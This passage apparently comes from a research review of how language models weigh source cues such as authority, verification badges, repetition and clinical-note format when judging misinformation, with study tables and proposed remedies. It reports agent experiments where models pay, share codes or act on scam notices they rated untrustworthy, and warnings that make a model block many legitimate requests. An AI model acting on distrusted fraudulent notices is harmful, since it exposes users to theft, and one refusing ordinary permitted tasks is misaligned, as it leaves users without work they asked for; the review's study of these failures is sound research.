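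The three models rank in the same order in both tests. That would happen by chance one time in six, but Gemini-3.1-Pro leads by a wide margin both times, which is the best evidence for a lasting difference between models. Being a Google model does not predict a high rank, since Gemma-4 is also from Google and comes last in both tests.

The advantage also doesn't clearly extend to other Gemini models. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) examined how much prestige influences which papers eight models recommend. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were the most resistant, with flip rates of 22.4% and 24.8%. A preview version of Gemini 3 Flash was less resistant. GPT-5.4 flipped half as often as it did in the trivia test, but the two tests measure different things. Prestige may be a reasonable ground for recommending a paper, whereas an unnamed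 source is a poor reason to abandon a known fact.

The paper recommendation study also compared how often each model mentioned authority with how often authority swayed it. GPT-5.4 mentioned authority least, at 8.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it 17.5% of the time but was swayed about as often as GPT-5.4. A developer who used mentions of authority to rank how easily it sways each model would therefore get the wrong order.

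### Two Claude models of the same generation

In Shapira and colleagues' tests, the widest gap within a family is between Claude Opus 5, which adopted a credible source's answer 27% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5, which did so 98% of the time. That 71-point gap is nearly as large as the 87-point range across all eight models in the trivia test.

Half of the suggestions were corrections and half were errors, so the overall rate is the average of two rates:

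overall rate = (rate for right suggestions + rate for wrong suggestions) / 2

For Opus 5, this average is 27% for credible sources, so it accepted at most 54% of the right suggestions, even if it rejected every wrong one. Sonnet 5's average is 98%, so it accepted at least 96% of the wrong suggestions. A fact-checking tool built on Sonnet 5 would accept almost every correction from a source that looks credible, along with almost every error, while one built on Opus 5 would avoid most of those errors but miss many corrections.

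Opus 5 resisted users more than Sonnet 5 did, but it distinguished less between users and credible sources. It followed credible sources 6 percentage points more often than users, compared with 20 points for Sonnet 5. One possible reason is that Opus 5 was more confident in its answers. Shapira and colleagues note that a more confident model would be less likely to change its answer, whoever contradicted it.

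### Enterprise and organisation names

For enterprise accounts, the relevant differences come from Huang and colleagues' study of Chinese short videos, which has much smaller samples. The models rated each claim from 1, very confident that it contained no misinformation, to 7, very confident that it did. The researchers turned the ratings into a belief score, which rewards doubt about false videos and belief in true ones. For a false video it is

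belief score = 100 × max((rating − 4) / 3, 0)

The score is based on rating − 4 for a false video and 4 − rating for a true one. A false video rated 6 scores 67, and one rated 4 or lower scores 0.

The table shows how much each model's average score changed when the researchers revealed the channel names. A fall on false videos means the model doubted them less, and a rise on true videos means it believed them more.

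| Model | False, enterprise (16 videos) | True, enterprise (26) | False, organisation (6) | True, organisation (18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.0 | +19.3 | −11.0 | +7.3 |
| o3 | +6.4 | −7.7 | −22.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | +4.0 | +7.6 | −5.3 | +3.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +4.3 | +10.4 | −5.3 | +16.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.0 | +11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −4.0 | −7.6 | 0.0 | +20.3 |
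| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.0 | +10.3 | −11.0 | +1.6 |
| Seed-1.6-Thinking | −8.3 | +15.3 | −27.7 | +20.4 |

The most striking changes are on false organisation videos, where Seed-1.6 fell from 61.0 to 33.3 and o3 from 44.3 to 22.3, but there were only six of these videos. Moving one video's rating by one step changes the average by 5.6 points, so Seed-1.6 lost five steps in total and o3 lost four. A single video can lose up to three steps, so two videos could account for either fall.

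Repeated runs give a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4o five times on the written claims without channel names, and its average over the 100 false videos had a standard deviation of about 1 point. If the variation is independent from video to video, the standard deviation would be about 4 points for an average over six videos and nearly 6 points for the difference between two such averages. The Gemini models' changes on false organisation videos are within that range, and the 11-point falls for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are borderline. The falls for o3 and Seed-1.6 are probably too large to be chance, unless these two models vary much more from run to run than GPT-4o. The difference between o3 and Seed-1.6 is a single step, which is too small to be meaningful.

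The Qwen models may have responded to the names despite their zeros. Both scored 27.7 on these six videos without names, so they already believed some of the false claims or were neutral about them. A name could have moved a rating from 3 to 1, making the model more confident in a falsehood, while its score for that video stayed at 0. On organisation videos that made true claims, where belief raises the score, the same two models gained 11 and 20 points.

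The comparison is firmer for true enterprise videos because there were 26 of them. By the same calculation, chance alone would give changes on these videos a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. Company names raised belief in true claims for GPT-4o, Seed-1.6, Claude Sonnet 4 and both Gemini models, but lowered it for o3 and Qwen2.5-VL. On false enterprise videos the changes were small and in both directions, so there is little sign that company names increased belief in false claims for these models as a group.

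Seed-1.6's gain on true videos had little to do with official status, since its score rose by 22.4 points for unverified accounts, slightly more than for organisations. On false videos, its score fell by 27.7 points for organisations but only 2.6 for unverified accounts. Almost any account name seems to have made the model more likely to accept true claims, but it was mainly organisations' names that made it more likely to accept false ones.

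Models from the same maker responded similarly for two of the three makers. The Gemini models' scores moved in the same direction in all four columns, and the Qwen models' scores never moved in opposite directions. OpenAI's two models diverged. On true enterprise videos, GPT-4o gained 19.3 points and o3 lost 7.7. Huang and colleagues found that o3 generally avoided confirming that a video was correct, which may have limited the effect of a reassuring name.

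### Repetition in a simulated feed

Models also differ in how they respond to repetition. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) asked four small models to act as social media users. Each model scrolled through five feeds of four posts, and one statement appeared in every feed. The model then rated that statement and three new ones for truth on a scale from 1 to 7. In other runs, the models rated importance, interest or sentiment instead, to show whether repetition affected belief in particular or raised every kind of rating.

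| Model | Effect of repetition on truth rating | Effect on importance rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

In Gemma-3, repetition raised truth ratings more than any other rating, which resembles the illusory truth effect in people. Qwen2.5 rated repeated statements higher on every measure, especially importance, which suggests a general response to familiarity. Repetition hardly changed Llama-3.1's truth ratings and had no significant effect on GPT-5-nano's.

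The size of the effect also depended on how plausible a statement seemed at first. Bouleimen and colleagues fitted an equation in which *r* is the average truth rating of a statement when it is new and *r*′ is its rating after repetition:

*r*′ = *r* + offset + (*r* − 4) × tilt

For Gemma-3 at the higher of two randomness settings, the offset was 0.868 and the tilt was −0.365. A statement rated 2 when new would rise by about 1.6 points when repeated, while one rated 6 would rise by only 0.14. Repetition raised the ratings of the least believable statements most, which is the worst pattern for a model that has to spot misinformation.

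These differences do not fully match Schuster and colleagues' finding that all 13 of their models came to favour a version of a fact that appeared twice. Their models included members of the Llama family, which barely responded to repetition in the simulated feed. In their experiment, a model had to choose between two conflicting versions of an invented fact, so repetition could decide the choice. In the simulated feed, nothing contradicted the statement, and the model could judge it from general knowledge. The choice of surrounding posts also accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, roughly as much as the statement itself.

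### Instruction tuning as a possible cause

Some differences between models may arise in instruction tuning, the training that turns a text-continuing program into an assistant that follows requests. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) compared four small models before and after this training. They used questions that each model could answer correctly and added a paragraph arguing for a wrong answer. The paragraph appeared either in a message from the user or in an earlier message from the model itself.

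The table gives the share of known answers that each model abandoned for the wrong one, averaged over three sets of questions.

| Model | User's message: before tuning | User's message: after tuning | Assistant's message: before tuning | Assistant's message: after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 54% | 71% | 63% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 81% | 62% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 56% | 77% | 62% | 74% |
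| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 71% | 66% | 74% |

Before tuning, all four models relied more on the assistant's message than on the user's. After tuning, all but Qwen2.5 relied more on the user's. Han and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts a model's attention towards the user. Their figures also show that three of the four models became more likely to accept the false paragraph from either speaker.

The models also differed much more after tuning than before it. Their rates for the assistant's message were within 4 points of one another before tuning and as much as 31 points apart afterward. Even the rates for Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, which have the same maker and size, moved in opposite directions. If larger models behave similarly, a company's latest tuning methods may matter more than the model family, which would fit the gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

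The evidence for this explanation is limited. The experiment varied who delivered a paragraph, not whether its source was credible, so it did not measure how tuning affects responses to verified or enterprise labels. It covered only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its prompts also told the models to answer "based on the document", so a tuned model that followed the false paragraph was partly obeying instructions. When the researchers added an instruction to rely on internal knowledge if the document seemed wrong, GPT-4o's rate of accepting misinformation fell by 69% on one set of questions and GPT-4o mini's by 20%, while the open models hardly changed. Some apparent differences in trust may therefore reflect how closely models follow a prompt.

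### Tests of the current flagship models

A literature search in December 2026 found no test of account names, badges or verification labels on the current flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The newest versions with comparable results are older:

| Maker | Newest tested with real channel names | Newest tested with a source described as credible or official | Current models with no test found |
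|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Google | Gemini-2.5-Pro and Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |

Jhang's hearsay experiment used slightly newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but named no sources. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026), a benchmark on the influence of citations, includes only smaller models from these companies, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini.

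Results for older versions don't reliably predict how current ones behave. GPT-4o and o3 came from the same company, but company names made one more likely to accept true videos as true and the other less likely, so neither result shows how GPT-6.2 Astra would respond to the same names.

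## What source cues do to misinformation detection and to actions

A source cue can lead any model into two errors. The model may accept a false claim because the account looks authoritative, as when a ministry's channel repeats a rumour about contaminated milk. Or it may reject a true claim because the person making it has no standing, as when a tenant with a new account reports a gas leak. Giving the source more weight makes both errors more common, but the model also rejects fewer true claims from institutions and accepts fewer false ones from people without standing. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends largely on how often claims from each kind of account are true.

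### When an organisation's name helps

The organisation accounts in the study by Huang and colleagues allow a rough calculation. When the researchers revealed the channel names, the average belief score of the eight models rose from 61.4 to 71.5 on organisations' true videos and fell from 47.1 to 36.8 on their false ones. That is a gain of 10.1 points on the true videos and a loss of 10.3 on the false ones. If *t* is the share of organisations' videos that are true, the overall effect is

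net change = 10.1*t* − 10.3(1 − *t*)

| Share of organisations' videos that are true | Net change in belief score |
|---|---|
| 20% | −6.2 |
| 50.5% | 0 |
| 75% | +5.0 |
| 90% | +8.1 |

The names help when slightly more than half of the videos are true. In the sample, exactly 75% were true, though the share on Douyin may be very different.

The formula also gives the two errors equal weight. If believing a false video does three times as much harm as doubting a true one, the loss is multiplied by three and the break-even share rises to about 75%. At ten times the harm, the share rises to 91%.

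This is only an illustration because it rests on six false videos. The break-even share would be 33% if the loss were 5 points and 60% if it were 15. The share varies even more between individual models. It is 24% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 87% for Claude Sonnet 4, while o3 gained nothing on the true videos, so the names could only harm its performance.

This study shows little sign that the models dismiss true claims because they come from unverified accounts. With the names visible, the models' average score on true videos was 71.6 for unverified accounts and 71.5 for organisations. On false videos, it was 73.0 for unverified accounts and 36.8 for organisations, so the models were far more likely to believe an organisation's false claim than to reject an unverified account's true one. However, the organisations' false claims were already hard to recognise with the names hidden, and the study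 left out news events, where a true report from an unknown eyewitness is probably most likely to be dismissed.

### Accounts that change hands

A familiar account can become less accurate overnight, because people buy and sell accounts. More than 22,000 Twitter users followed @InfoVacunatePy, a government-linked account that posted updates on vaccination sites. In 2022, it became affiliated with Paraguay's ruling party after somebody allegedly sold it.

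*Chameleon Channels* (Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin, 2025) describes this case and measures how often the same thing happens on YouTube. A YouTube channel keeps the same identifier when its name changes, so the researchers could follow 4,641 channels advertised on Fameswap, a marketplace for social media accounts, for about five months from October 2024. They counted a channel as repurposed if nothing connected its new name and handle with the old ones and its description didn't mention its past. By this test, 1,024 channels were repurposed, with more than 193 million subscribers between them. One had attracted 1.19 million subscribers with entertaining facts and then became a political news channel.

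After the change, 53% of the repurposed channels carried content on subjects that YouTube's policies regulate, such as politics, health and investment. The researchers did not check whether the videos were true, so this figure does not measure misinformation. Political content was slightly more common on the repurposed channels (21.7%) than on a comparison group of channels that had kept their identity (18.7%), while cryptocurrency content was much more common (11.6% compared with 1.4%).

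Subscribers mostly did not react to the change, and their numbers grew on average afterward. YouTube removed repurposed channels no more often than other channels listed on the marketplace. In a much larger sample of about 1.4 million channels, Cuevas and colleagues estimate that 0.25% changed identity within three months, or roughly 1% a year if that rate holds. A buyer needs little money, since the average sale with a disclosed price was $731.

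Channels can be sold, so the age or subscriber count given to a model sometimes reflects a previous owner's record. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested favoured sources with more followers, which are what a buyer pays for. *Chameleon Channels* did not examine verification marks, so it does not show how often a channel keeps its badge after a sale.

Huang and colleagues removed the channel names from the videos and gave each video five names from the true set and five from the false set. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL judged a video more favourably under a name from the true set, whether or not the video itself was true. Swapping the names resembles a change of owner, so a false video would presumably get the same advantage on a channel bought from an honest owner.

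Suppose organisations post 100 videos, 75 of them true, so that showing their names improves the models' average score by 5 points. If people who buy or steal such accounts then add 50 false videos, only half of the 150 videos are true and showing the names no longer helps, even though the models and the names have not changed.

Some deceivers use another party's name without buying its account. Cuevas and colleagues cite "Ripple XRP", a YouTube channel named after a cryptocurrency, which had 114,000 subscribers. Scammers used its livestreams to steer viewers to fraudulent sites. They also mention attackers who hijacked the US Securities and Exchange Commission's account and posted tweets that moved markets. A closer look at the account would expose the fake channel but not the hijacking, because the hijacked account did belong to the regulator.

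### Publisher information in detection systems

Which source cues reach a model depends on what its developer puts in the prompt. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) reviews 175 papers and separates signals in the content, such as emotional appeals, from signals in the context, such as a user's statistics, a website's reputation or the number of shares. According to the survey, researchers commonly judge a source by the credibility of its posts. A system that then uses the source's rating to judge those same posts counts some of its evidence twice.

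*Debunk and Infer* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) prints the prompt used to test general-purpose models on FakeSV, the collection of Chinese news videos from which the 77% figure for trusting verified publishers came. The prompt tells the model to act as an experienced fact-checker and gives it frames from the video, the title, the on-screen text, "Publisher Information" and viewers' comments. The model must answer 1 if the video is more likely fake and 0 otherwise, and may not express uncertainty. The prompt doesn't explain how much weight to give the publisher.

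If the researchers scored "fake" as the class to detect, the published precision and recall show which kinds of errors the models made. The table compares these scores with those from a rule of believing every verified publisher and nobody else, calculated from Li and colleagues' counts for FakeSV. The third row gives results for a longer procedure by Yan and colleagues, in which DeepSeek-R1 reasons over descriptions of the video's text, pictures and sound, and extra information such as author profiles.

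| Method | False videos passed | True videos rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 31% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 51% | 9% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with step-by-step analysis | 41% | 8% | 76% |
| Believe verified publishers only | 29% | 16% | 77% |

Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen2.5-Omni are almost equally accurate, but they make different kinds of errors, which an accuracy score doesn't distinguish. One accepts twice as many false videos, and the other rejects more than three times as many true ones.

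A rule that uses only the verification badge and ignores the video did at least as well as any of the three methods, which had the publisher's details and much else. The comparison is rough, because the rule's figures cover the whole collection, while the models were tested only on its most recent videos. The publisher field may also have lacked the verification status. Still, these models seem to have gotten less from the full record than the badge alone offered. The rule is not a good substitute for them, because it would fail once people who spread false news acquired enough verified accounts.

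Removing the publisher's details and measuring the change in accuracy, a test called an ablation, would show what those details contribute. Yan and colleagues ran this test for pictures and sound. Without pictures, the accuracy of the DeepSeek-R1 procedure fell from 75.7% to 72.0%, and without sound it fell to 74.4%. They did not remove the publisher's profile, so its contribution remains unknown. Their full system, which they trained on the collection, reached 87.7%.

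In one of their examples, a model mentions an account's status and gets the answer wrong. A video titled "You can now catch fish on the bus" showed a flooded bus in Shanghai. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that unverified accounts may exaggerate their titles, then judged the video true because the pictures supported its "core facts". The collection labels the video fake. The model apparently treated the missing badge as a reason to excuse the title.

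Other evidence suggests that models can often tell true claims from false ones when no speaker is named. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate 490 false claims from fact-checking sites and 466 news items from the Associated Press and NPR on a scale from 1 to 7. The news items scored 2.1 to 2.4 points higher. The gaps barely changed when the researchers excluded every item with quoted speech, an opening such as "Says X claims" or a named US politician. However, the models may have relied on the style of professional news writing or recognised rumours from their training data.

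In the video study, Huang and colleagues told four models that a false video had between 100 and 10 billion views, with likes, shares and comments to match. Unexpectedly, the models judged the video less credible when the numbers were higher. The researchers think popularity strengthened the models' first judgement. But they tested only false videos, so high numbers may make the models judge any video less credible, true or false. Also, 10 billion views is hard to believe for a short clip about food.

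### False medical advice in clinical notes

A medical document's format can indicate authority even when the document names nobody. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested this effect in a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* by giving 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing fabricated medical information. The material consisted of hospital discharge notes, simulated clinical cases and social media posts, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

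Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems* reports that the models accepted the false information in about 32% of cases overall and in almost 47% when it appeared in a discharge note. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* likewise reports that the models were more likely to accept claims from doctors than from social media. In HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concludes that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

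*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* also tested claims reworded to include common fallacies. Most fallacies made the models less likely to accept a claim, perhaps because bad arguments triggered more cautious responses. Appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments made the models more likely to accept it. With some exceptions, larger models resisted the misinformation better.

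The comparison between notes and posts does not isolate the effect of the source, because discharge notes also differ from social media posts in vocabulary and subject, and a false line in a note may be surrounded by accurate details. Relying on a patient's record also makes sense when a model is summarising it, since clinicians' notes are presumably right far more often than wrong. By the break-even reasoning above, deferring to notes would usually improve accuracy. But a single false instruction about a drug can do so much harm that a hospital might reasonably want its software to check even a source that is nearly always right.

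### Acting on notices that a model distrusts

Detecting misinformation matters less if a model still acts on claims it rates as not credible. Models increasingly work as agents that use software tools to send messages or make payments. Kanaan and colleagues tested whether rating a notice as low in credibility stops an agent from following it.

The researchers wrote 196 false notices from fictional organisations. Of these, 79 were requests for payments, passwords or similar details, and 117 contained false information about schedules, places or procedures. In one, a bank claimed to have locked the customer's account and asked for a one-time code. The model first rated the notice's credibility from 1 to 7. In the same conversation, the user then asked it to comply with the notice. The model could submit a web form, send a payment, share a message or add a calendar event. These actions had no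 effect outside the simulation.

The table shows how often each model took the harmful action. The last column covers only notices that the model had rated as untrustworthy (3 or lower).

| Model | No rating requested | Rating requested first | Rating requested first, and notice rated 3 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
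| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% |

Distrust did not reliably stop any of the five models from acting. Gemini-3.6-Flash refused every request involving payments or passwords, but it acted on 48% of the notices about schedules and procedures, even though it rated them just 1.7 on average. The type of risk seems to have mattered more than the rating.

Acting on a distrusted notice can be reasonable. The user had asked for the action, and a model can't know whether a fictional university has moved an exam. When users merely forwarded the notice with the necessary details and asked the model to handle it as it thought best, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level. For notices rated 3 or lower, they fell from 67% to 27%. Much of the problem therefore came from models obeying the user. The scoring also treated models the same whether or not they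 warned the user when acting.

#### Why asking for a rating changes the result

Asking for a trustworthiness rating first lowered harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average. This may be because the rating stays in the conversation, and sending a payment would be inconsistent with having just called the notice untrustworthy. The question may also prompt the model to consider fraud. Both explanations fit the finding that the effect was 27 points for payments and passwords but only 7 for schedules and procedures. The experiment did not separate them, but reminding the models of their rating just before they acted cut harmful actions by a further 16 points, which favours the first explanation.

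Most experiments on source cues ask the model for a judgement, so the model may look more careful than it would be in ordinary use. For example, few people will ask an assistant to rate a bill's credibility before asking it to pay the bill.

*Beyond Belief* held the source constant by pairing each false notice with a genuine one from the same fictional organisation, and it did not vary account badges. Its closest test of a credibility cue was adding spelling mistakes, a generic greeting and urgent capitals to the notices. These changes lowered the average rating by almost a full point on the seven-point scale but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. If badges work similarly, removing one might change how a model rates a payment request much more than whether it pays, though nobody appears to have tested this.

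#### Warnings

The researchers also tried a 44-word warning, telling the model that urgent deadlines, account checks and fee demands are common in fraud and that it should verify such claims through an independent official channel.

| Model | Harmful actions: no warning | Harmful actions: warning | Genuine requests completed: no warning | Genuine requests completed: warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
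| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

The reduction was statistically significant in every model except Qwen3-14B. Longer messages that added examples of misleading claims worked no better. All these messages helped the models, including Qwen3-14B, rate genuine notices above false ones, though Qwen3-14B's actions barely changed.

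For Gemini-3.6-Flash, the warning prevented 22 harmful actions per 100 false notices and blocked 41 legitimate ones per 100 genuine notices. If one notice in a hundred is false, the warning is worthwhile only when a harmful action is at least about 185 times as bad as a missed legitimate one. For Gemma-2-27B, the threshold is about 35 times. Both thresholds are plausible for a stolen password but not for a wrong calendar entry. The simulation had no tool for contacting an official channel, so a model that followed the warning's advice could do little except hold back, which may explain some of the blocked requests.

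#### Training

Training had larger effects. Kanaan and colleagues trained two models on 249 false notices, each paired with a reply that declined to act, and 249 genuine ones, each paired with the right action. They trained a control version of each model on genuine notices only. They tested every version on 204 real deceptions, about half scam text messages and the rest claims from fact-checking archives. The table gives the share of these deceptions on which each version took the harmful action.

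| Model | Rating requested first | Untrained | Trained on genuine notices only | Trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 78% | 97% | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 92% | 98% | 71% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Yes | 87% | 99% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-9B | No | 94% | 99% | 44% |

Practice with only genuine notices made both models more willing to carry out harmful requests. A company that trains an agent only on successful tasks could weaken the agent's defences in the same way.

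Training on both kinds gave much better protection, but much of it disappeared when the models weren't asked for a rating. Without the rating, Llama-3.1-8B's results varied so much between three training runs that the benefit may be due to chance. With the rating, Gemma-2-9B completed 84% of genuine requests, compared with 99% for the control version, while Llama-3.1-8B lost only about 3 points. Adding one of the longer warning messages to the training cut harmful actions to 13% in Llama-3.1-8B and 7% in Gemma-2-9B, but the models then completed only 76% and 72% of genuine requests, respectively. The researchers advise against the combination.

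## Whether the reliance on source cues can be corrected

The fraud warnings that Kanaan and colleagues tested stopped many harmful actions but also blocked legitimate ones, and a remedy for source deference could fail in the same way. A model that ignored every source would never accept a false claim because a ministry made it, but it would also miss the ministry's corrections. A good remedy makes a model accept fewer false claims from trusted-looking sources without making it reject many more true ones. Several studies have measured only the reduction in false claims accepted.

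### When a remedy improves accuracy

Both effects can go into one formula. Suppose a model working alone answers a share *a* of two-option questions correctly, and a source is right with probability *p*, whatever the question. A remedy lowers the share of right answers that the model abandons when the source is wrong by *w*. It also lowers the share of errors that the model corrects when the source is right by *c*. The change in the model's accuracy is

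change = *a*(1 − *p*)*w* − (1 − *a*)*pc*

The first term is the right answers the remedy saves, and the second is the corrections it prevents. If the remedy weakens the source's influence equally in both cases, *w* equals *c* and the formula simplifies to (*a* − *p*)*w*. A uniform reduction in the source's influence therefore helps only if the source is less accurate than the model.

A model that is right 80% of the time on its own reaches 95% accuracy if it always follows a source that is right 95% of the time. A remedy that makes it follow the source only half the time cuts the flip rate, the share of its right answers that it abandons when the source is wrong, from 100% to 50%. But accuracy falls by 7.5 percentage points, because the model also rejects half of the source's corrections to its wrong answers. If the remedy cut the flip rate by the same amount but reduced the share of corrections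 accepted only from 100% to 95%, accuracy would rise by about 1 point, assuming the model's errors and the source's are independent.

### Instructions

The simplest remedy is to tell a model how to treat its sources, but in Dessai's worksheet experiment, the official key heading swayed models despite an instruction to ignore it. On questions where each model had a stable preference, the heading raised the rate of giving the key's answer by 23.3 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 23.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.0 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

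Every prompt contained the instruction, so the experiment shows how much deference remained but not how much the instruction removed. It also can't show whether the instruction made answers less accurate, because the questions had no single right answer. In a smaller trial with objective questions, Dessai found cases where a wrong authority cue misled Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash despite the instruction, but did not measure how often. Even perfect compliance would have a drawback, since a model that ignores answer keys becomes less accurate whenever the keys are better than its own answers.

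Schuster and colleagues instructed models to identify which sources supported each answer and assess how credible those sources were. The instruction ended, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." It moved the models back towards the government's version of a fact when a social media user's version appeared twice. In the Qwen models, it reduced the influence of one user's repeated table more than that of two users who agreed, which is appropriate because only a second user can add evidence.

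The instruction restored the original ranking of sources in Llama-3.1-70B but not in most of the other models. A version without the sentence about repetition worked almost as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from asking about credibility.

Ashkinaze and colleagues tried four prompts in their experiment with real news sites. Each prompt replaced "What do you think now?", the plain question that followed a site's claim.

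| Prompt | What the model had to do | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | Reason in writing before answering | Improved two measures of how models respond to a claim's accuracy |
| Reliability | Rate the site from 0 to 1, then change its answer more for reliable sites | Improved source discernment |
| Bayesian | Treat its first answer as a prior belief and the site's reliability as the strength of the evidence | Improved source discernment but lowered truth discernment |
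| Defence | Say whether its first answer was right, and keep it if so | Improved correct defence |

With the reliability prompt, source discernment was still only about 0.09. Even a model that followed its own ratings of the sites perfectly would reach only about 0.41, because those ratings were imperfect. Giving the models the expert scores would remove that limit, but the researchers did not try it.

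The Bayesian prompt made models change their answers too much and abandon more correct ones. It instructed them to "update significantly" for highly reliable sources but did not have them estimate how sure they were of their first answer, which a Bayesian calculation requires. The experiment also penalized trust in reliable sites unusually heavily, because four fifths of the claims were false and the researchers attributed them to reliable and unreliable sites alike. A site's reliability was therefore unrelated to whether its claim was true, so better source discernment could not make the answers more accurate, though it probably would on the real web.

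The defence prompt protects right answers, but across all trials models more often moved from a wrong answer to a worse one (22.1%) than abandoned a right answer (8.2%). The prompt also depends on the model's confidence being a reliable sign that its answer is right, so it may encourage a model to keep a wrong answer that it gives with high confidence.

Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend adding such explicit instructions to systems that search the web, since they add little overhead. That seems reasonable for the step-by-step and reliability prompts, although neither comes close to solving the problem.

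### Training a model to disregard repetition

Schuster and colleagues also trained a model to answer as if it had seen a repeated table only once. They kept one copy of Gemma-3-4B fixed as the teacher and added a small set of trainable weights to a second copy, the student. Each training example had two prompts, one that showed two conflicting tables once each and another that repeated one of those tables.

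Training minimised a loss with two parts:

*L* = λ D(*f*ₜ(*C*ᵤ) ‖ *f*ₛ(*C*ᵤ)) + (1 − λ) D(*f*ₜ(*C*ᵤ) ‖ *f*ₛ(*C*ᵣ))

Here *f*ₜ and *f*ₛ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the two answers, *C*ᵤ is the prompt without repetition and *C*ᵣ is the prompt with it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities *Q* is from another set *P*:

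D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*i*) ln(*P*(*i*) / *Q*(*i*))

It is zero when the two sets match. The first part of the loss keeps the student close to the teacher on ordinary prompts, which preserves the model's existing preferences between sources. The second part compares the student's answer to the repeated prompt with the teacher's answer to the unrepeated one. λ is 0.2, so the second part counts four times as much as the first.

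Suppose the teacher gives the registry's date a 70% probability when each table appears once, but only 35% when the rival table appears twice. The student starts out identical to the teacher. The table of losses covers that starting point and two things the student might learn.

| Student | Registry's date, tables shown once | Registry's date, rival table repeated | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 35% | 0.20 |
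| Ignores sources and repetition | 50% | 50% | 0.08 |
| Ignores repetition only | 70% | 70% | 0 |

A student would lower its loss by ignoring sources altogether, but it can reach zero only by keeping its preference for the registry.

The training data covered 12 invented entities, with newspapers and private individuals as sources. The researchers tested the student on the other 361 entities, with government agencies and social media users as sources, so the student had seen neither the facts nor the types of source. They also added the instruction to consider credibility. The table gives averages over seven training runs, in percentage points. The repetition gap is how far repeating the rival table shifts the model's preference.

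| Government agency against | Repetition gap before | Repetition gap after | Preference for government before | Preference for government after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No source | 45.9 | 9.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Social media user | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

When the government's rival was a table with no source, training reduced the repetition gap by 79.2%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. Subtracting the gap from the preference gives the model's preference when the rival table appears twice. The model favoured the repeated table with no source by about 16 points before training, but favoured the government by 12 afterwards. When the repeated table came from a social media user, the government's lead after training was only about 2 points, which is close to neutral.

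This is the best result among these remedies because the researchers measured both the harm removed and the preference kept. But a preference for government agencies is only a proxy for accuracy, and the student model inherits any bad preferences the teacher model has. The results also combine training with an instruction, and they cover one small model and exact copies of a table. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would have solved the problem in their experiment. On the web, copies are harder to recognise, and a filter that ignored sources might also delete independent confirmation.

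To correct deference to authority, the method would need a training target that depends on how reliable each source is. The answer the model gives without a duplicate is a sensible target because the duplicate adds no information. But a credible source does add information, so a student that learned to answer as if the source were absent would learn to ignore good evidence.

### Removing the authority direction

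Kumar and Chopra tried to reduce deference by changing a model's activations, without further training. They calculated an authority direction from the average shift that right and wrong endorsements cause in the activations, then removed it while the model read a note endorsing a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model followed the source to the wrong answer on trivia and on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks.

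| Model | Trivia: before | Trivia: after | PIQA: before | PIQA: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 42.7% | 5.2% | 57.3% | 4.5% |
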